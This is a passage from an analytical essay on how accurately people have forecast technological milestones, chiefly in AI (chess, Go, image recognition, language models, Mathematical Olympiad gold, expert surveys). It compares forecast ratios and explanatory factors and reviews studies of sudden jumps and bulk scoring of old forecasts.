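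| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | in 1997 an audience mistook a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing | about 4, if an audience counts |
| Psychologists will mostly state their theories as computer programs, or as descriptions of how programs behave | some do | too vague to score |

Only the chess prediction had a clear endpoint. According to a chapter on Simon by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman complained at the time that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those words meant.

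Hans Berliner, later a world champion at correspondence chess, remembered laughing at the chess prediction. In a tribute reproduced on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had never played in a tournament and showed serious weaknesses even in casual games. He was writing after Deep Blue's victory and got the year of the speech wrong, so he may have remembered his reaction too favorably. But his reasoning was sound, because a forecast had to combine Simon's knowledge of how fast the programs were improving with Berliner's knowledge of how good a world champion is.

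Simon never conceded that the predictions were a mistake. In 1998 emails with Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Berliner recalled Simon explaining that such predictions push a field toward important goals. On that view, the ten-year deadline was partly a target, like the dates set for the wartime bomb project, though Simon had no comparable budget to help him meet it.

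### What other researchers expected

The mathematician I. J. Good was more optimistic than Simon. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed every human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had become sixteen years later in the space of eight years. The forecast ratios so far are 4.0 for the 1962 forecast and 2.3 for the 1970 one.

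Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do", but on the same page he expected people to keep an advantage in work that needed flexible movement or face-to-face contact. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many other errors, so the quotation is poor evidence.

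In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed less famous researchers, asking 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. 27% expected it within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years, while the largest group, 42%, correctly expected it to take more than 50. The pioneers' forecasts were therefore not typical of the field, at least by 1972. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

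By the mid-1970s most researchers had become cautious. Programs that worked on small, simplified problems failed on larger ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had expected this in a 1965 report, which AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented. Excitement returned in the early 1980s with *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them saved a computer manufacturer an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems.

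### Why Deep Blue taught so little about intelligence

Some early researchers had expected that building a champion chess program would bring them close to general intelligence, because they believed that a few principles governed all intelligent behavior and could be found in chess as easily as anywhere else. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. He wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a program that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

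Deep Blue, which IBM built, won mostly by search. A chess program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. With b moves available at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining b^d positions. A method called alpha-beta pruning, which Newell and Simon and several others invented separately, skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best it reduces the number to about

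2 × b^(d ÷ 2)

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking twelve turns ahead means examining about 2 × 35⁶ = 3.7 billion positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, so it would have needed 18 seconds. A Go player has about 250 moves, so the same search would mean examining 2 × 250⁶ = 490 trillion positions, which would take 28 days at the same speed.

AI's pioneers had assumed that only a program with humanlike understanding could beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue showed that fast chips, pruning and rules tuned by experts were enough. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, wrote that the ideas that work for chess are inadequate for Go. They were even less use for holding a conversation or recognizing a face. By 1990 specialists in computer chess could see the victory coming, because their programs improved steadily as hardware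 got faster. A win in the late 1990s was about as likely if general AI was a century away as if it was a decade away (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it gave almost no evidence about which was true.

People who took Shannon's second option and narrowed what they meant by thinking are sometimes accused of moving the goalposts. They had a good reason in this case, because a machine had reached the milestone without having the ability it was supposed to indicate.

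### Image recognition, 2012

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a *neural network*, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. The 2011 winner had improved on the 2010 winner by less than three percentage points.

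The basic idea was decades old, but the scale was new, with 1.2 million training images and two graphics chips that ran for about a week. Many computer vision specialists had regarded neural networks as a dead end, and most of them switched within two years, almost as fast as fusion laboratories had switched to the tokamak. Both groups had a measurement they couldn't easily dismiss. In the ImageNet contest, all the teams had trained on the same pictures, and the organizers had kept the test answers secret.

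The result was strong evidence that neural networks would take over image recognition, but much weaker evidence about human-level AI. That November, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

Hinton was later too optimistic about image recognition in radiology. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores the forecast as missed.

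### Go, 1997 to 2016

Two months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Go was hard to program because it has so many possible moves and because nobody knew a simple way to score a position, whereas in chess counting the pieces is a reasonable start.

People who worked on the problem gave shorter estimates. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that a champion-level Go machine would exist within ten years. In spring 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. Coulom told *Wired* that winning without a head start might take another ten years, but that he did not like to make predictions.

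AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. One of its neural networks, trained on millions of positions from human games, suggested promising moves. Another estimated who was winning, which solved the scoring problem. AlphaGo still searched ahead, but against Fan Hui it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

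Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method, since he had expected the kind of brute-force search that won at chess. Coulom knew more than almost anyone about Go programs, yet his estimate was wrong by a factor of five. He had sensibly based it on how quickly programs like his were improving, but that rate could not account for a different method or for a company willing to spend far more than academic programmers could. Lee also misjudged AlphaGo after studying its games against Fan Hui. He predicted that he would lose at most one game, but the program had kept improving in the five months between those games and his own match.

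AlphaGo was better evidence of progress toward general AI than Deep Blue, because its designers had not written its knowledge of Go by hand. In 2017 a successor learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. But games suit this kind of learning because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. AI researchers apparently kept this in mind. In a large survey weeks after the match with Lee, their median forecast still put human-level AI 45 years away.

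### GPT-3, ChatGPT and Geoffrey Hinton

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a *language model*, which is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It had 175 billion adjustable connections, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Earlier models usually needed more training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often translate, do simple arithmetic or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

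OpenAI's own researchers had reason to expect some improvement. A few months earlier they had found that a model's prediction error was roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of connections, as long as data and computing power did not run short. Ten times as many connections would therefore cut the error by about 16%. The formula resembled the one for quantum error correction, but it did not predict which abilities would appear at which level of error, or what level would amount to human intelligence.

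GPT-3 persuaded some insiders that simply making models larger would bring a lot of progress. It did not persuade Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, who had been one of the main believers in neural networks before 2012. He compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude airplanes to reach the moon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called the excitement about GPT-3 excessive.

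ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, changed far more minds with a much smaller technical advance. It was a version of a model that programmers could already use, with extra training to make it helpful in conversation. Members of the team later said its popularity surprised them because they did not think it was much more capable than models already available. For people who had followed language models closely, the release had a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning it gave them little reason to change their views. Other people had missed the earlier evidence and could now test a language model on any question they liked.

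Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. Two days later he put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He had changed his mind partly because of demonstrations and partly because of an argument about how digital and biological brains differ. Google's language model could explain why a joke was funny. The best models also seemed to know far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, and identical copies could instantly share what each had learned.

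Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for their work on neural networks, also shortened his estimate that year. LeCun still thought language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. The three had worked on the same ideas for decades and had access to the same models, so ignorance can't explain their disagreement. Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts. In a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

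### What surveys of researchers recorded

The views of a few famous researchers can't show what a whole field believes. Researchers have surveyed AI experts more than a dozen times, and the best series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe asking people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continued without major disruption. They turned each person's answers into a probability curve, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average reached 50%.

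| Survey | Responses | 50% chance of human-level AI | 50% chance that machines could do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Walsh, 2017 (AI researchers) | 200 | 2065 | not asked |
| Walsh, 2017 (robotics researchers) | 101 | 2061 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

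The early date in the first row, from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), probably reflects who answered the survey. More than 40% of the responses came from people at conferences on general AI, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) points out, and those groups gave the earliest dates. People outside the field can be even more optimistic. Toby Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of an article about a poker program, and their median date was 2039.

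From 2016 to 2022 the median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys moved by only one year, although GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved thirteen years in the fifteen months that included ChatGPT's release. The later survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but people from the added venues gave similar answers, so the larger pool doesn't explain the shift.

The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks they forecast in both 2022 and 2023, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics competition, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. ChatGPT seems to have changed the researchers' general sense of how the field was going. If they had mainly learned from it that specific obstacles were smaller than they had thought, these dates should have moved more.

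Wording affected the forecasts as much as any of these events did. The survey asked some people for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it would arrive by given years. In 2023 the median wait was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. Respondents also expected AI to take much longer to do every job than every task, though jobs are presumably made up of tasks. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in both 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain it. They note that people answering about jobs first had to consider surgeons, truck drivers and others one at a time, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

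Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in their 2018 survey that forecasts also depended on the share of paid tasks AI had to be able to do. Their 164 respondents expected AI to be able to do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

The response rate is a weakness too. When Grace (2024) posted a summary called *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15% of those invited had answered, and that people unworried by AI might have ignored the invitation. Grace and her colleagues found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but they could not check the opinions of people who never replied.

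Other kinds of forecast have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus, which defines AGI by particular tests, fell from about 50 years away to about five. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more conservative in spring 2026. Its superforecasters, who have outstanding records of forecasting world events, gave a median of 2047, three years earlier than its experts' median.

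### Forecasting the Mathematical Olympiad

No one can check those dates yet, but some forecasts of specific feats can now be checked. One such feat is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI researchers proposed as a challenge in 2019, so several groups had made numerical forecasts of it before it happened. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six hard problems, worth seven points each, and about one in twelve wins gold.

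In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, publicly compared their forecasts. Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, gave it at least 16%. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. The median date forecast for a gold medal was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters.

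In July 2024, Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold, though people had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, then sharply raised their odds of gold by 2025. Their later prices looked much better than the 2022 estimates, but the traders had already seen AI come close to gold, so the comparison does not show that markets forecast better than experts.

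In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the normal time limit. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the result surprised even many people at his company. Neither system solved the hardest problem. Christiano had put the chance of an AI doing so at only 4%.

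The experts gave this result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. This is modest evidence about who understood AI better.

Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. In 2025 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

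Forecasts for research mathematics were later still. In AI Impacts' newest survey, from December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these in September 2026. The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one by 2040.

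| Forecast | Made | Date predicted | What happened | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | May 1997 | 4.0 |
| Best Go players beaten (Hut) | 1997 | 2097 or later | March 2016 | 0.2 or less |
| Champion-level Go machine (Hsu) | 2007 | within 10 years | March 2016 | right; 0.8 if read as 2017 |
| Go without a head start (Coulom) | 2014 | about 2024 | March 2016 | 0.2 |
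| AI better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | about 2021 | scored as missed | 2.0 so far |
| Olympiad gold (AI experts) | 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 | 0.4 |
| Olympiad gold (superforecasters) | 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 | 0.2 |
| Long-standing mathematics problem (AI researchers) | December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 |

Some forecasters did well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey about 2025 whose participants were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports that predictions were about right for tests related to AI research. These forecasters were predicting only one year ahead. Their median forecast was also unusual, with AI beating people at every mental task by 2030, so their success is weak evidence of how well the average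 researcher predicts.

### Whether the error changed direction

The table mostly fits the usual account that AI researchers promised too much before 2000 and have expected too little since about 2015. But the date Hut forecast in 1997 was far too late, and the one Hinton forecast in 2016 was too early. Driverless cars also arrived later than their makers promised after 2015.

Part of the apparent change comes from who made the forecasts. The best-known early dates came from a few enthusiastic founders, while recent ones mostly come from surveys and tournaments. Michie's 1972 survey is the closest early equivalent to a modern one, and its largest group of respondents was not overoptimistic. The heads of AI companies are today's nearest equivalents to Simon, and they still tend to predict advances too early. Of five prominent public forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September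 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon be writing 90% of code.

Todd thinks the company leaders' errors were small. In his view, someone who read their six-month forecast as six to eighteen months would have done well, which amounts to a forecast ratio between 1 and 3. He found that over the eighteen months to October 2026, researchers, superforecasters and the public nearly all predicted slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters and the public the least accurate. He includes his own forecasts in this criticism. One of his mistakes was to treat a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as trivial, when on the type of curve these tests usually follow it represents as much progress as a rise from 10%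 to 20%.

The case for a real change is strongest for feats that a computer can attempt on its own and that someone can score, such as games, examinations and programming problems. Since 2014, forecasters have repeatedly expected these feats later than they came, with less excuse each time. Stephanie Chan, one of 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that the speed of progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Anyone who expects the next feat to come sooner than forecast, as the last few did, should move the forecast earlier now.

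Only the early forecasts of human-level AI have clearly failed. The AI Impacts median forecast, made in 2023, was that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It would score about 0.3 if this happened in 2030, after 7 years instead of 24, and 2.0 if it happened in 2071, after 48 years.

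## What separated accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones

Forecasts prompted by milestones in eight technologies (counting machine translation separately from the rest of AI) ranged from almost exact to wrong by a factor of 25. As before, "so far" marks a lower bound.

| Milestone | Who was convinced | Date inferred | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing glider, 1901 | Wilbur Wright | human flight in 1951, as he recalled it | 1903 | 0.04 |
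| Better glider and thrust tests, 1902–03 | the Wrights | no date, but "no question of final success" | December 1903 | right, no ratio |
| Public flights, 1908–09 | aviators, armies, the public | airliners with hundreds of passengers by 1934 (Grahame-White and Harper) | 1970 | 2.8 |
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | Compton's committee, May 1941 | chain reaction within 18 months | December 1942 | 1.03 |
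| Critical-mass calculation, 1940 | MAUD Committee | material for a bomb by the end of 1943 | July 1945 | 1.6 |
| Revised bomb calculations, 1941 | Compton's committee, November 1941 | bombs in 3 to 4 years | August 1945 | 1.07 |
| Chain reaction, 1942 | project leaders, mostly convinced already | their plans already had dates | July 1945 | not scored |
| Separation plants running, 1944 | Groves | uranium bomb about 1 August 1945 | 6 August 1945 | 1.02 |
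| ZETA, 1958 | Harwell and the press | fusion power about 1978 (Cockcroft) | none yet | 3.4 so far |
| T-3 tokamak, 1968–69 | fusion laboratories | demonstration reactor in 1998 (US planners) | none yet | 2.3 so far |
| Laser ignition, 2022 | physicists who had doubted it | power plant after a few decades of research (Budil) | not yet due | none |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973 | biologists | products in 5 to 10 years, as one person recalled | insulin approved in 1982 | about 0.9 |
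| Urban Challenge, 2007 | engineers, Google, General Motors | driverless cars about 2018 (General Motors) | public rides in 2020 | 1.3 |
| Waymo's test driving, by 2018 | Waymo | a million trips a day about 2022 | about 70,000 in 2026 | 2.2 so far |
| Quantum error correction, 2024 | specialists, mostly convinced already | 28% to 49% chance of code-breaking within ten years | not yet due | none |
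| Translation program, 1954 | its sponsors | machine translation solved in 3 to 5 years | not by 1966 | more than 3 |
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Simon and Newell | computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hut | best Go players beaten in 2097 or later | 2016 | 0.2 or less |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hsu, writing in 2007 | champion-level Go machine by 2017 | 2016 | 0.8 |
| Crazy Stone's win at Go, 2014 | Coulom | Go without a head start about 2024 | 2016 | 0.2 |
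| Image recognition, 2012 | Hinton, speaking in 2016 | AI better than radiologists by 2021 | scored as missed | 2.0 so far |
| GPT-3, 2020 | AI experts in a 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold in 2030 | 2025 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | surveyed AI researchers | AI better at every task by 2047 | not yet due | 0.1 so far |

### Six explanations

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counts a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast time, which means a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. By that rule, six of the 18 forecasts with usable ratios were accurate. Six things might explain why:

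- **Principle:** no basic scientific question stood between the milestone and the endpoint.
- **Steps:** the remaining steps were few, and someone had listed them.
- **Scale:** people knew that a larger or faster version would work better.
- **Money:** the work got the money it needed in time.
- **First example:** the endpoint was a first working example and not dependable use.
- **Team:** the forecaster belonged to the leading team of the time.

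| Forecast | Ratio | Principle | Steps | Scale | Money | First example | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb (Groves) | 1.02 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chain reaction (Compton's committee) | 1.03 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bombs (Compton's committee) | 1.07 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recombinant drug | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unknown |
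| Go machine (Hsu) | 0.8 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Driverless cars (General Motors) | 1.3 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Human flight (Wilbur Wright) | 0.04 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Go (Coulom) | 0.2 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Go (Hut) | 0.2 or less | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Olympiad gold (AI experts) | 0.4 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bomb material (MAUD) | 1.6 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
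| Radiology (Hinton) | 2.0 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A million trips a day (Waymo) | 2.2 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Demonstration fusion reactor | 2.3 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Large airliners | 2.8 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Machine translation | more than 3 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Fusion power (Cockcroft) | 3.4 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
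| Chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 4.0 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Accurate when yes** | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 11 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 11 |
| **Accurate when no** | | 2 of 10 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Many of these answers are debatable, and anyone who gives them now knows how the forecasts turned out.

Whether a technology was known to improve with scale best distinguishes the accurate forecasts from the inaccurate ones, though there are exceptions. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons, a second separation plant makes more uranium, and a bigger tank of bacteria makes more protein. Hinton's radiology forecast was too early and the Olympiad forecast was too late, even though both concerned neural networks, which were also known to improve with scale. The formula for a language model's error couldn't be converted into an Olympiad score.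 General Motors' forecast was close to correct without any such rule about scale.

Forecasters who had a short list of steps were also more accurate, with two exceptions. Wilbur Wright had named the three problems of flight by September 1901, but he still couldn't predict how long they would take to solve. The MAUD Committee also had a good list, but the date it forecast was too early.

Knowing that a technology worked in principle was neither necessary nor sufficient for an accurate forecast. Compton's committee predicted the date of the chain reaction almost to the week, before anyone knew whether natural uranium could sustain one. People knew in 1914 that airplanes could fly and in 2018 that cars could drive themselves, but forecasts of large airliners and large driverless fleets were wrong by a factor of two or more.

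The kind of endpoint predicts the direction of an error better than its size. All five inaccurate forecasts of dependable use were too early, by a factor of at least two. Among inaccurate forecasts of a first example, some were too early and others too late. The recombinant drug is the exception, since a drug has to be dependable before regulators approve it. Its makers could test each batch and throw away the bad ones, an advantage that carmakers lack.

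Being on the leading team did not help experts forecast dates, since only two of eleven such forecasts were accurate. Insiders often had a reason to name an early date, such as raising money or encouraging their field. Reviewers with access to the work, such as Compton's committee, may be better placed to forecast dates than the people doing it. Insiders were much better at predicting whether something would work. By December 1903 the Wrights knew they would fly, while most experts elsewhere thought flight was impossible or far off.

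The effects of steps, scale and money on accuracy are almost impossible to separate. The four accurate forecasts with a short list of steps also had a known effect of scale and enough money, and three of the four were about the wartime bomb. The MAUD forecast comes closest to a test of money alone. It relied on much the same physics as the American forecasts, but most of its error disappears if we count from when large-scale funding arrived. This suggests that money mattered, but we can't tell from it whether the same money would have rescued the 1976 fusion plan, which also lacked a settled account of how hot plasma loses heat.

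Money can also make a forecast too late, as it did for Coulom when a rich company took up Go.

### Sudden jumps

All these cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) studied more systematically how often technology suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend. The researchers started from about ninety suggestions, many of them answers to their questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then looked for historical data on measurable quantities, such as the longest bridge span or the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

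They measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has made

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 = 100 years of progress in 5 years,

which is a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years large. They called it robust if, in their judgment, the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

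Researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress in 38 trends. Only 14 of the jumps were both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all 14. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. This share is closer to an upper limit than an average, because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* judged that 12 of 50 technologies had had a big jump, and guessed that a third of these would survive closer study, which would leave four in 50, or 8%.

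Nuclear weapons were one of the ten events. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from about half that of TNT to about twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But most of the other milestones that convinced experts were not far ahead of trend. Flight speed records had no jump of more than ten years until 1956, and the ratings of the best chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018. Even the 2012 image-recognition result was less than ten years ahead of its trend, though that trend was only two years old.

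Some jumps were predictable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it is launched at about 7,000 knots or more. Slower missiles couldn't set a transatlantic speed record because they couldn't get across. Anyone who had seen that rockets were improving faster than airplanes could have predicted that the record would leap once rockets had the range. The first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was similar. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't beat ships across the ocean until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships.

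### Korzekwa's four patterns

Rick Korzekwa worked on the same project and noticed several regularities. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four:

1. The first version of a technology is usually of little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks.
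2. Improvement then speeds up. The brightest artificial light had doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years.
3. Less famous advances usually come shortly before the big one. Doctors already had a much better drug against bacterial infections before they had penicillin.
4. Experts disagree about what will work right up to the demonstration. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

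Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, and he estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. He also names two exceptions. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate through several changes of technology, and the first atomic bomb was already a usable weapon. He attributes the bomb's exception to secrecy, hurry and the scarcity of the material, which left little room for a crude trial version.

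The first pattern helps explain why forecasts of dependable use were so often too early. People who have just seen a first version tend to underrate how bad it is. Fast improvement, the second pattern, doesn't always bring a useful product soon, even though it seems to support early forecasts. Stanley's reliability rose twentyfold in seven months, but a public driverless service was still fifteen years away.

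The fourth pattern is easy to misuse. Experts argued about the laser just before it worked, but they have also argued about fusion power for seventy years. If they disagree in both situations, their disagreement isn't evidence of whether a technology is close or far away.

### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Other researchers have scored large collections of old forecasts. The company behind the study by Fye and colleagues later did a second one, led by Mullins, at Muehlhauser's request. Mullins took 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could determine the outcomes of 435. After removing twelve extreme misses, she compared success rates by method.

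| Method | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% |
| Extending a trend described in words | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% |
| Random guess (calculated) | | 21% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% |

All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the experts' poor result in the table may show only that one panel did badly. The accuracy of trend forecasts also varied widely by source, from 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% in a NASA report on space.

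Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but her figures don't support this. Her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing. Expert opinion scored slightly below guessing, though the difference was not statistically significant. Muehlhauser also doubts the figure for guessing, which assumes that forecasts are spread evenly over 1 to 36 years and that events could fall anywhere in a 59-year period. Other assumptions would give a different figure.

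Both studies found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which leaves out many of the forecasts that were too early, so her finding doesn't rule out that people tend to expect things too soon.

The two studies had different results for long forecasts. In the earlier one, 38% to 39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Mullins found similar success rates for forecasts of ten years (34%) and more than twenty (37%). Her rule also allows a larger absolute error in longer forecasts, with three years allowed in a ten-year forecast and nine in a thirty-year one.

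A third study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), was far more encouraging. It examined 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other ways of handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armor averaged 0.65.

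Much of the gap between 0.76 and Mullins's figures comes from differences in scoring rules. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world by 2020, so they counted a technology that arrived fifteen years early as a success, whereas Mullins counted it as a failure. They also dropped the caveats in the original forecasts and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. They call the latter omission perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

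Forecasts about information technology also did well among the hundred that Kahn and Wiener made in 1967. A panel judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, compared with less than half in other fields. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its steady trends of rising capability and falling cost were already visible by then.

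None of these studies can establish what makes a forecast accurate. Muehlhauser notes that people using different methods rarely forecast the same events, so a method may seem accurate only because it was used on easier questions. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since few expected anyone to check their forecasts.

### Trends against experts in energy costs

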